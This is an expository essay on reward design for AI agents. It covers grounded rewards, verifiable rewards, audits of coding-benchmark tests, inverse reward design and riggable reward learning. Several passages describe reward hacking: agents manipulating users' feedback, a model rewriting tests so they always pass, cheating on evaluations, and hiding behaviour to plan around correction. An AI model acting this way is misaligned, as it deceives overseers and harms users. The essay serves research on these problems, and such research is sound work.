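Silver and Sutton make the best-known case for rewards from the environment in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert rates a model's advice before anyone has acted on it. The rating doesn't measure the results of following the advice, and the model can't discover strategies that the expert underrates. Silver and Sutton prefer *grounded rewards*, signals that arise from the environment after the agent acts. A language tutor could get its reward from exam results, and an agent looking for stronger materials could get it from simulated measurements of tensile strength.

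People can also supply grounded rewards by reporting the consequences of an agent's output. Someone who bakes a cake from the agent's recipe and says it was tasty does this, whereas an expert who approves the recipe without baking it only predicts how the cake will turn out. The difference could be large in practice. The people who judged programs for Wen and colleagues had at most ten minutes, and a user who ran the same programs for a month would probably have found many of the faults they missed.

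Silver and Sutton also appeal to the history of science. An agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved past each view by running experiments. This is a good argument for testing an agent's beliefs against the world but a weaker one about rewards, because the experiments overturned theories rather than goals.

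The signals Silver and Sutton list include profit, exam results, cost, error rates and hunger. People usually want profit and exam results to rise and the others to fall, but the measurements don't show which direction is better, just as the record of the 100 trials in the hall didn't show which room the robot should aim for.

Silver and Sutton don't claim that the environment can settle this. They accept that an agent with one fixed signal couldn't be steered towards whatever its user wants, and they sketch a scheme with two levels. At the lower level, the agent maximises a reward computed from measured signals. At the upper level, a neural network chooses and combines the signals to suit the user's goal, and the user's feedback adjusts the network. In a simple version, the reward is a weighted sum of measurements $m_i$:

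$$r = \sum_i w_i\, m_i$$

Suppose a user asks the agent to improve her fitness, and the network starts by giving 1 point for every 1,000 steps and 1 point for every hour of sleep. A day with 20,000 steps and 6 hours of sleep earns 26 points, while a day with 10,000 steps and 8 hours of sleep earns 18, so the agent pushes her to walk more and sleep less. When she reports that she is exhausted, the network cuts the reward for every 1,000 steps to 0.1 points. The first day now earns 8 points and the second earns 9, so the agent changes its advice. The scheme's main attraction is that a little human feedback, in this case one complaint, can guide everything the agent learns from the tracker.

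The final standard in this scheme is the user's satisfaction. Steps and sleep are means to it, and experience can show that they were badly chosen, as it could with Lonnie's glass of milk.

### Byrnes's reply

Byrnes, who has called for a research field devoted to reward design, agrees that agents that learn from experience could become extremely capable. But Byrnes argues in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that the two-level scheme would make them dangerous. An agent can raise a measured signal in ways that nobody wants, such as attaching a step counter to a paint shaker, drugging a user to make them sleep longer, or bribing an examiner to give good marks in Spanish.

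Silver had suggested in a podcast that feedback would guard against this. If an agent began to cover the world in paperclips, people would become distressed, and the agent would respond by changing what it optimised. Byrnes answers that feedback and signs of distress are also measured signals. An agent can improve them by making people's lives better, but also by forcing or manipulating them into giving the right signals. In the fitness example, the user's complaint corrected the weights only because the agent had no influence over what she reported.

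Byrnes also doubts that the upper level would have anything good to choose. He imagines a system that sets the weights on 100 measured quantities. If a capable agent would behave dangerously under every set of weights, a perfect method of choosing among them wouldn't help. He calls the range of options a "100-dimensional snake pit". He supports the premise with examples and offers to find the flaw in any reward function that someone writes down, but he doesn't prove it. The premise is fairly plausible for an agent that can outwit the people who take the measurements, but much less plausible for an app that can only send its user a daily message.

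Byrnes accepts that training an agent, watching what it does, and changing the reward if engineers don't like the result works well for present systems. He expects this method to fail once an agent can foresee the change and plan around it, for instance by hiding what it is doing. Rewarding only short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour, might make an agent safer, but it would also remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. Byrnes thinks some reward function would probably make a very capable agent care about people, although nobody yet knows how to write it.

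Both sides of this dispute agree that the target is the user's real well-being, but they disagree about whether measured signals are a safe proxy for it. Even if no agent could game the scheme, someone would still have to decide whose feedback counts when an owner and a neighbour share a robot.

### Unit tests and proof checkers

In programming and mathematics, a computer can check the agent's work directly. A *unit test* is a short program that runs code on a chosen input and compares the output with the right answer. A *proof checker* verifies that each line of a formal proof follows from earlier lines by the rules of logic. Engineers typically give a reward of 1 for work that passes and 0 for work that fails. Researchers call this *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, because a fixed rule replaces the learned reward model.

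AlphaProof learned to prove theorems using rewards from an automatic proof checker. According to Silver and Sutton, it started with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written, generated 100 million more by working with the checker, and became the first program to achieve a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A confident tone or invented evidence can sway a human judge but not a proof checker. However, someone must first state the problem in formal language, and if that statement is wrong, the program can earn full reward for proving the wrong theorem.

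One common training method, group relative policy optimisation, has a model attempt each problem several times. It then calculates how far each attempt's reward $R_i$ is above or below the average for the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If two of eight programs pass the tests, those two each get an $A_i$ of 1.73 and the other six each get −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from that problem.

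The damage from a faulty test therefore depends on the fault. A test that rejects every correct program mostly wastes the problem, because all eight attempts fail. A test that accepts unfinished programs is worse, because it can make unfinished work more common. If a test accepts only programs that use a particular function name, training rewards the model for guessing that name. Byrnes mentions a more extreme case, in which a model that can edit the tests gets a high score by replacing them with an instruction that always reports success.

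### When the task is prediction

Prediction is the one task in which the world provides the right answer as well as the measurement. If a model's job is to predict what will happen next, engineers can wait for the outcome and reward the model for being right. Testing a goal then becomes the same as testing a belief, at least once someone has decided that the model should predict.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *RLVR-World*, trained a small language model to predict what happens in text games. The model reads a description of the objects in a game and an action, such as cleaning a dish. It then has to state the new condition of the objects, the points earned and whether the game is over. In the simplest version, it receives a reward of 1 if all of this is correct and 0 otherwise. These are its scores on 2,954 test cases, in percent:

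| Model | Action changes nothing | Action changes something | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.0 | 0.1 | 7.1 |
| After imitating a larger model's answers | 38.9 | 24.2 | 32.9 |
| With the 1-or-0 reward added | 73.6 | 33.1 | 57.0 |
| With a reward tailored to the games | 83.7 | 33.8 | 63.2 |
| GPT-4, for comparison | 73.9 | 51.6 | 64.8 |

Reinforcement learning nearly doubled the overall score without anyone having to say which outcomes they preferred. Game points were treated as a prediction target like any other.

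Most of the improvement was on actions that change nothing, which made up about 59% of the test cases, judging by the scores. The best small model almost equals GPT-4 overall but is far worse at predicting what an action will change, which is presumably what matters most when planning the next move. Engineers still have to choose the test cases, as they did with wet and dry floors.

A reward for exact matches also has the same flaw as the improper scoring rule that rewarded a forecaster for claiming that the robot never slips. A model earns the most reward by always predicting the most likely result, however uncertain that result is. This is harmless in a deterministic game, but an engineer who wants true probabilities needs a different reward.

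Wu and colleagues also used the method to train a model that predicts video from a robot's camera. Ordinary likelihood training had led the model to repeat frames, since much of the picture stays the same from one moment to the next. A few hundred steps of reinforcement learning cut the repetition rate from 48.6% to 9.9%. But when the researchers trained five versions, each on a different measure of image similarity, each version generally did best on its own measure. They acknowledge that such measures don't fully capture what users want from a predicted video. The original model also overtook the trained one when each could make up to 100 predictions and keep the best, which would be expected if reinforcement learning had narrowed the range of the trained model's predictions.

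Better prediction can make an agent better at its tasks. With the improved model of web pages from the same paper, an agent completed 14.3% of its tasks instead of 12.1%. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) reports larger gains from training one language model both to predict and to act. The model tries some tasks, and for each action it predicts the text that the environment will return. A second network turns the predicted and actual texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the model gets a reward of 1 if the lists are close enough. The researchers tested it on household tasks described in text (ALFWorld) and on customer service with simulated customers (τ²-bench). The table gives the percentage of tasks completed:

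| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Reward for correct predictions | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| Reward for completing tasks | 81.0 | 38.0 |
| Predictions first, then tasks | 87.9 | 43.7 |

The model improved at both kinds of task without any reward for completing them. In ALFWorld, its share of invalid or inefficient actions fell from 59% to 39%. A control model trained on the same data but rewarded only for using the right format reached just 15.1% and 32.2%, so exposure to the environment doesn't explain the gain. But in ALFWorld, rewarding the model for completing tasks helped far more than rewarding it for predicting.

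The researchers also tried having a large language model judge the predictions. The success rate in ALFWorld fell from 32.6% to 14.5% when the judge gave yes-or-no verdicts, and to 3.6% when it could give partial credit. The paper reports that the judge sometimes rewarded responses that exploited its weaknesses. All these reward functions were meant to reward correct prediction, and the researchers could tell which worked best by counting completed tasks.

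### Audits of automatic tests

Automatic tests are often less reliable than they look. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, gives a model a real request to fix or improve software and grades the result with hidden tests, most of which the software's developers wrote. A solution has to pass every test. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit, published in February, of 138 of those 500 problems. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they found. The auditors judged that 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the request didn't mention. For example, one request was to make a program called pylint read Python's type hints, but the tests required a function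 named `get_annotation`, so a working solution that used another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. For example, the developers of a mathematics library had fixed three faults at once, and the tests covered all three, but the request described only one. The other 5.1% had various problems.

The 59.4% error rate applies only to problems OpenAI chose because its o3 model had failed to solve them consistently in 64 attempts. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the rate for the whole benchmark would be about 16%. But choosing problems this way tends to reveal tests that reject correct solutions and miss tests that accept incorrect ones, since a lenient test makes a problem look easy.

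Some models passed flawed tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the request alone. In one, the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the name of a required setting from the software's release notes. Training with a test like this would reward memory over skill.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, covers its 731 public problems. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious ones, which then went through two separate reviews:

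| Review of the 286 problems | Judged broken | Share of all 731 |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents, with a researcher's final decision | 200 | 27.4% |
| Five software engineers per problem | 249 | 34.1% |

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken, and it withdrew its recommendation. This audit also looked for lenient tests, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the review by AI agents. Neither review covered the 445 problems that the filter had passed, so the real total could be higher.

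Both audits examined benchmarks, which measure what a model can do after training. Engineers also use tests of this kind as rewards, and the same faults can then distort training. The audits suggest that faults are hard to remove, because three experts had already approved every problem in SWE-bench Verified. They don't show how common such faults are in training data.

Even a sound test can give a misleading result if a model cheats. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, ran into this problem in June 2026 when estimating the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task (in skilled human working time) that it completes half the time. The estimate depended on how METR counted cheating, and METR didn't consider its figures robust. Suppose, for example, that a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30.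 Its success rate is 70% if cheating counts as success, 50% if it counts as failure, and about 63% if the testers discard those 20 tasks.

In 2025, Byrnes predicted that AI companies would soon correct flagrant lying and cheating without new ideas, because they can penalise cheating just as they reward right answers. A year later, the companies had evidently not finished correcting these behaviours.

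### What makes a test wrong

The auditors needed a standard other than the test itself to call a test wrong, and in effect they used what a competent engineer would take the request to mean. For SWE-Bench Pro, the engineers read the request, the tests and a reference solution, and formed their own view before looking at the automatic analysis. The AI agents could also study the surrounding code, since a request that seems vague to an outsider may be clear to someone who knows the project's conventions.

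People can apply this standard fairly consistently. When the agents had named a type of fault, the engineers' labels agreed in 74% of cases. For example, hardly anyone who asked for type hints would care whether the solution contained a function called `get_annotation`. A test that checks for that name is a bad proxy for the request, and the auditors could establish this without deciding whether the request was worth making.

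But the same test had worked well for pylint's developers, who wrote it to check one particular change that did include a function with that name. Running the test again can't reveal a fault, because it does what they designed it to do. It became a bad test when someone used it to grade other solutions.

The auditors also had to decide whether to blame the test or the request. If the person who reported one fault in the mathematics library wanted all three fixed, then the tests matched her wishes and her description was incomplete. OpenAI described this kind of mismatch as tests that were too wide in the February audit, and as underspecified prompts in the July audit.

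## Choosing what an agent should optimise

Engineers have to settle on some reward function before they can train an agent, even if no observation could show which one is right. Researchers have suggested several ways to choose. Each relies on a different standard for what makes a reward function good:

| Way of choosing | Standard | Where the standard comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Score reward functions by a separate measure of success | The measure | The designer, or natural selection |
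| Keep several candidate reward functions | Doing acceptably well by the candidates | What the designer wrote, and assumptions about why |
| Learn the reward function while acting | Facts the agent can discover but not change | Whoever decides which facts count |
| Treat all feedback as open to correction | What people still endorse after correcting themselves | People's judgements, including judgements of earlier judgements |
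| Follow norms for a social role | The norms | Negotiation among the people affected |

### A separate measure of success

An agent can learn from one reward function while its designer judges it by something else. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, call the designer's measure *fitness*, after evolution, and define the best reward function as the one that leads to the highest fitness on average:

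$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}\big[F(h)\big]$$

Here $h$ is the whole history of an agent that learns from $r$ in an environment drawn at random from some range, and $F(h)$ is its fitness. Finding $r^*$ is called the *optimal reward problem*.

The best reward function for an agent is often different from fitness itself. Singh and colleagues showed this in Hungry Thirsty, the small world that Booth and colleagues later used. Fitness was the number of steps without hunger, so thirst didn't count directly. Over lifetimes of 75,000 steps, many of the 3,240 reward functions they tried led to more fitness than any function that ignored thirst. The best one gave −0.05 to an agent that was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 to one that was only hungry, a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. With some other functions, agents went without thirst far more of the time but ate too rarely.

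In another experiment, food appeared inside closed boxes, but only in the second half of the agent's life. The best reward function gave a slightly higher reward when a box was half open, so agents practised opening boxes for 10,000 steps before the boxes held food. Once food appeared, these agents ate at nearly their full rate immediately, while agents rewarded only for eating first had to learn to open boxes.

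These rewards differ from the fitness measure by more than shaping, so their EPIC distance from it would be greater than zero. The reward function closest to the target is therefore not always the best one to train on.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, studied when an agent's reward should differ from its designer's goal. Their agent searched three dead-end corridors for worms and planned a fixed number of steps ahead. The designer wanted it to eat as many worms as possible, and could add a reward for actions that the agent hadn't tried recently. With no planning, the agent acted at random and the extra reward made no difference. With eight or more steps of planning, it could always plan a route to the worm and didn't need the extra reward. Between these extremes, the extra reward helped a great deal, sometimes as much as planning two steps further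 ahead.

The effect was larger when the agent could see a worm only by standing on it:

| Agent | Steps per worm |
|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | About 116,000 |
| Acts at random | 167 |
| Rewarded for eating and, more heavily, for actions not tried recently | 13 |
| Remembers where it has looked and plans without limit | 9 |

This agent did much worse than random when given the designer's own goal. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a different reward. The designer also has to find the better reward function, which took a long search in these experiments. *Strong Mitigation*, by Bratman, Singh and colleagues, calls such results "weak mitigation" of an agent's limits, meaning that helpful reward functions exist.

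Anyone who has a measure of fitness can test a reward function by the rollout method, but the test doesn't check whether the measure itself is right. The owner and the neighbour would each supply their own measure, as would two users of Silver and Sutton's grounded rewards. Natural selection favours reproductive success, a measure that nobody chose. This may explain why people enjoy sugar, but it doesn't show that they ought to want more descendants.

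### Several candidate rewards

Designers often can't calculate the measure they care about and can only write down a rough substitute. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a robot should treat the written reward function as evidence of what the designer wants. They assume that she is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to behaviour she likes in the environment she has in mind:

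$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w) \propto e^{\beta V_w(\tilde{w})}$$

Here $\tilde{w}$ is the reward function she wrote and $w$ is a candidate for the one she really wants. $V_w(\tilde{w})$ is the value, measured by $w$, of the behaviour that $\tilde{w}$ produces in that environment, and $\beta$ measures how carefully she chose.

Suppose a robot's owner lives in a flat without stairs and writes a reward of 1 for entering the kitchen and 0 for everything else. She then moves to a house with a staircase. She might not mind the robot falling down it, or she might value a fall at −10. Both preferences lead to the same behaviour in the flat, so she was equally likely to write this reward in either case. The robot should therefore conclude that the reward is no evidence of how she feels about falls. A robot that took the 0 literally would treat a fall as harmless.

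Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated robot that had to cross dirt and grass to reach a target. The written reward function did not account for lava, which was absent from the training map but made up 5% of the test maps. Robots that considered many candidate reward functions and chose the route with the best worst-case reward entered the lava much less often than robots that followed the written reward function literally. The method still worked when each square was described only by 50 numbers, with no label for lava. It worked less well when the reward depended on a classifier that could mistake lava for the target. The reward designer was also simulated and made only simple mistakes.

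The method assumes that one of the candidate reward functions is close to the true one. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) adds that the robot must know which reward functions the designer was choosing from and how she expected it to plan. *Inverse Reward Design* also points out that a robot this cautious will avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as unfamiliar lava.

The robot also needs a rule for combining the candidates. Taking the average seems natural, but the result depends on the scale of each candidate. Suppose two candidates are equally likely and the robot has to choose between actions A and B:

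| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 10 | 6 |
| Candidate 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Average | 5 | 5.5 |
| Candidate 2, halved | 0 | 2.5 |
| New average | 5 | 4.25 |

Halving every number in candidate 2 doesn't change its preferences, but it makes the robot switch from B to A. Even error-free comparisons would never show which version of candidate 2 is right. The formula for inverse reward design sets a scale only on the assumption that the designer would have been equally careful whichever candidate is true. $\beta$ multiplies every value, so halving a candidate has the same effect on the probabilities as supposing that she chose half as carefully.

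One could instead rescale each candidate so that its best option is worth 1 and its worst 0. A and B then tie. But suppose the robot could also take action C, worth −90 under candidate 1 and 0 under candidate 2. After rescaling, A is worth 1 and B 0.96 under candidate 1, while A is still worth 0 and B 1 under candidate 2. Adding C therefore makes B win easily, even though C is not the best option under either candidate.

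Choosing by the worst case has a different weakness. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe how the result depends on where each candidate's zero lies. Measured from A, B is worth −4 by candidate 1 and 5 by candidate 2. The robot picks A, because A is always worth 0 and B's worst case is −4. Measured from B, A is worth 4 and −5, so the robot picks B. The robot picks whichever action serves as the zero unless the other is better by every candidate. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) likewise lists comparison with a baseline as one way to make a robot cautious. In the lava experiments, the best baseline was the robot's average behaviour in the training environment. This is a sensible default because the designer has at least thought about that behaviour, but someone still has to choose it.

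### Rewards learned while acting

A robot could avoid some of this guesswork by asking. But if it asks while it is already trying to earn reward, the answers affect how much it can earn, so it has a reason to influence them. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who will take up whichever career a parent recommends. Banking is easy and earns 10 by the banker's reward function, while medicine earns 1 by the doctor's. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child will ask the mother, which teaches the child nothing and in effect lets the child choose its own goal.

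Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's actions can change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. An agent with a riggable process may act against every goal it could have. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because banking then gives 10 − 1 = 9 points, more than the 1 from medicine. But asking the father is better by both the banker's reward function (10 instead of 9) and the doctor's (1 instead of 0). The paper proves that any riggable process leads to such choices under some relabelling of its reward functions.

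Preventing a shift in the average isn't enough. For example, a coin toss might decide whether an agent plays white or black at chess. Normally the agent gets a reward if its own side wins, but before the toss it can choose to get the reward if its own side loses instead. Either way, it has a 50% chance of wanting white to win, so the process isn't riggable. But the agent will choose to be rewarded for losing, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

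A stronger condition rules this out. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world, which the agent's actions can reveal but not change:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

Here $h$ is what the agent has done and seen, $\mu$ is a way the world might be, and $P(R \mid \mu)$ is the chance that $R$ is the right reward function in that world. The child's process meets this condition if the parents are sure to agree, because asking either one then reveals the same fact.

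Designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by basing it on what would have happened without the agent's influence. For example, an agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour can write the reward itself. It gains nothing by tampering with the envelope if it is instead told to maximise the reward that the person would have written had the agent never been switched on.

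Armstrong and colleagues tried this on a small grid with money worth 10 to a banker and a stethoscope worth 1 to a doctor. Each step cost 0.1, and the father stood nearer than the mother. They counted the mother's answer as the correct one, and compared an ordinary agent with a counterfactual agent, whose goal was whatever the mother would say if asked:

| What the agent knows beforehand | What the ordinary agent does | Its return | Counterfactual agent's return |
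|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to give either answer | Asks the father and does as he says | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They will agree, but it doesn't know on what | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When both parents will say "doctor", the ordinary agent does better by its own standard if it never hears the answer. Until it asks, it gives equal weight to the two reward functions, so the money still counts for half.

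The fix works only because the researchers had decided that the mother was right. That decision is part of $P(R \mid \mu)$, which no history can correct, and is one of the normative assumptions that Mindermann and Armstrong said people must supply. Someone also has to define "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers can protect the process from the agent by fixing everything in advance, but then they cannot correct their own mistakes.

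### Feedback that nobody treats as final

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski wants AI systems to learn human values in a similar way to how children learn language. Some sentences are correct English and others aren't, but nobody can state all the rules, every large collection of texts contains errors, and native speakers make mistakes. Children learn to speak correctly anyway, and some end up speaking better than their teachers. Demski calls this kind of learning *learning normativity*. In AI systems, it would leave every part of the process open to correction, including ratings, rules and loss functions.

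Such a system would have to be able to reinterpret old feedback. If the owner explains that she has been mistaking the dark study for the kitchen, the system should reinterpret all her past approvals, while allowing for the possibility that her explanation is wrong. People could comment on the system's reasoning as well as its results. They might reject the inference "she approves, so it must be good" even if it predicts her ratings perfectly. More ratings could not correct that inference, because they would only confirm its predictions.

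But if the system learns how to interpret feedback, it also has to learn how to learn that, and so on without end. Demski sketched a way to collapse these levels into one, using a *quantiliser*, a program that optimises only mildly. It ranks plans from a fairly safe source by an imperfect value function, then picks at random from the top few per cent. If one plan in 10,000 is catastrophic and the program picks from the top 1%, the chance of catastrophe is at most 1 in 100, even if the value function ranks all the catastrophic plans first. In Demski's scheme, quantilisers also choose the value function, the source of plans and the percentage for the next round, until another round would make no difference. The process could end in many places, and people's feedback is supposed to steer it towards a good one.

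Demski himself found two serious flaws. The scheme permanently sets the effect of each piece of feedback when someone gives it, so it doesn't allow the reinterpretation he wanted. And harmful programs present at the start could plant subtle faults in later rounds and then disappear, so most feedback would never reach them. The scheme would also need an enormous amount of computation.

Other researchers criticised the aim as well as the design. One doubted that people can give good feedback about learning to learn, since in abstract discussions they often miss points that would be obvious in a concrete case. The same critic thought a system with a passable understanding of helpfulness might do well enough without learning at every level. Another doubted that the process would achieve much unless its starting point was already safe. Demski answers the criticism that the aim is too ambitious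 by arguing that anyone who could explain how another method does better could tell the system, which would take the explanation into account.

Language is also an unusually favourable case, because English speakers mostly want to understand one another and so have a reason to converge on the same usage. But the owner and the neighbour could correct their own judgements for years and still want the robot in different rooms.

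### Norms for a social role

People who want different things may still agree on how a shared AI system should behave. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that AI systems should meet standards that suit their social roles and that the people affected would negotiate. Maximising a reward learned from preferences seems acceptable to them for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. It is a poor fit for a lifelong assistant, because people's preferences change over time, and serving their current preferences can shape their later ones.

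Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead describe a good assistant as one that wouldn't presume to know what its user wants. If she faced a hard choice, it would inform her without pretending one option was best. It would respect her values as well as her latest request, and it would refuse to harm other people for her.

They point out that much current training already aims at standards of this kind. People who compare a chatbot's answers for a company usually judge which is more helpful, truthful or harmless, not which they would enjoy more. Their ratings are evidence of how well an answer meets the standard, so even a sincere rating can be wrong.

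The main alternative is to add up everyone's preferences, and a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi seems to support it. Suppose the owner, the neighbour and the robot all satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, the two people share the same beliefs, and the robot prefers one outcome to another whenever both people do. Then the robot's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

$$U = w_1 U_1 + w_2 U_2$$

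The theorem doesn't determine the weights. If candidates 1 and 2 in the example of scale are the owner's and the neighbour's utilities, halving his numbers switches the robot from B to A, though his preferences haven't changed. Comparing how much the two care requires a justification from outside the theory, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that one is available in general. They also think that no single system could compute the best outcome for everybody, and that no company or government would have an incentive to build one for that purpose.

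Negotiated norms can give people protections that adding up preferences or taking a vote wouldn't. For example, most users might say they would enjoy new stories copied from a living author's work. A majority vote would allow the copying, but a negotiated norm could let the author veto it.

Norms are also fairly easy to check. If the owner and the neighbour agree that the robot goes to the kitchen on weekdays and to the study at weekends, anyone can see whether it does. But the terms may reflect bargaining power. A neighbour who controlled the only charging point might get five days instead of two. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves note that many social norms are oppressive, so a norm isn't acceptable just because people follow it, and negotiators need some idea of what makes an agreement fair. Their paper offers a research agenda and does not claim to settle these questions.

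### Principles that conflict

Even people who agree on their principles may find that they can't satisfy them all. In 2018, the computer scientist Peter Eckersley applied a group of impossibility theorems from ethics to AI. They grew out of puzzles like this one, which comes from Parfit:

| Population | People | Well-being of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Mixed | The same 10, and 990 others | 10 for the first, 0.1 for the others | 199 |
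| Large | 1,000 | 0.2 | 200 |

Many people would accept three claims about these populations. The mixed one is no worse than the small one, because it only adds people whose lives are worth living. The large one is better than the mixed one, because it has more total well-being and shares it equally. The small one is better than the large one, because its members live very well while lives in the large population are barely worth living. Together these claims form a cycle, which no utility function can represent.

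Eckersley concluded that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives shouldn't have a single exact objective. He suggested uncertain objectives instead, such as several complete rankings, each with a probability. The conflict remains, because every ranking of the three populations breaks at least one of the claims. The probabilities of breaking each claim therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one claim has a probability of a third or more of being broken. But a system with several rankings can detect when they disagree and leave the decision to a person.

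A utilitarian would reject the opening argument by giving up its third claim and preferring the large population. This position is consistent, and some philosophers accept it. For designers who don't, Eckersley's proposal again raises the problem of combining candidates, because someone has to choose the probabilities and decide what the system does when it can't wait for a person.

### Rewards and learned goals

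Byrnes's call for a field of reward design avoids most of these disputes. Almost everyone would agree that an AI waiting for a chance to murder its programmers is misaligned, so researchers can look for reward functions that would prevent this without first deciding between the kitchen and the study.

Most existing reward functions are what Byrnes calls *behaviourist*, meaning that they depend only on what the agent does and what happens as a result. A penalty for lying therefore becomes a penalty for getting caught. Human brains seem to have other kinds of reward. For example, someone who realises that a remark made an hour ago was a compliment feels pleased, although nothing around her has changed. Byrnes suggests studying rewards that depend on an agent's thoughts, with human sympathy and pride as examples. Engineers would need a way to read those thoughts, and he offers a sketch of how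 the brain might do it.

One reader proposed searching for good reward functions automatically, in simulated worlds where many agents have to cooperate. Byrnes replied, as he had to Silver and Sutton, that searching doesn't help if every option is bad, and that finding better options requires more theory. He agreed that experiments would then be needed to set the details, since people do badly if one of their innate drives is far too strong or too weak. But the tests could still mislead, because an AI raised among other AIs might come to care about them but not about people.

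There is a more basic objection to all this effort on rewards, which is that a trained agent may not pursue its reward at all. During training, the reward determines how the learning procedure adjusts the agent. The agent usually doesn't receive it as an input when choosing what to do, so it acts on whatever it has learned. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, name the common belief that training produces a model that fully satisfies its objective the *Objective Satisfaction Assumption*, and argue that it is practically always false. They divide the shortfall into three parts:

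$$\underbrace{L(\hat{f}) - L(\tilde{f})}_{\text{optimisation}} + \underbrace{L(\tilde{f}) - L(f_{\text{class}})}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{L(f_{\text{class}}) - L(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}}$$

$L$ is the error in the situations the model will face in use. $\hat{f}$ is the trained model, $\tilde{f}$ is the model that would fit the training data best, $f_{\text{class}}$ is the best model a network of that size could represent, and $f^*$ is the best possible model. The three parts are the differences in $L$ between each model and the next. In practice none of them is exactly zero, because training stops early, data are limited and networks are finite. Limited data matter most for the agent's goal, because many different goals can fit the same examples. For example, a program trained to recognise insects in nature photographs may learn to look for leaves.

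Maier and colleagues also argue that developers can't tell in advance how much optimisation will turn such a gap into a disaster, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a firm limit on optimisation. The first part of their argument is sound but proves little by itself, because a model that mislabels one photograph in a million also violates the assumption. Whether the gap is dangerous depends on its size and on how it changes in new situations, and the decomposition doesn't determine either. The rest of the argument relies on the claim that capable agents will tend to resist correction, which some researchers dispute.

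A gap between reward and goal can be welcome. Byrnes gives the example of people who refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicts. The drug would produce a strong reward in the brain, but they act on values they have learned. Some people who are already addicted take medicines that block the reward. Most of us would approve, but a programmer who had written the brain's reward function would see an agent disabling that function.
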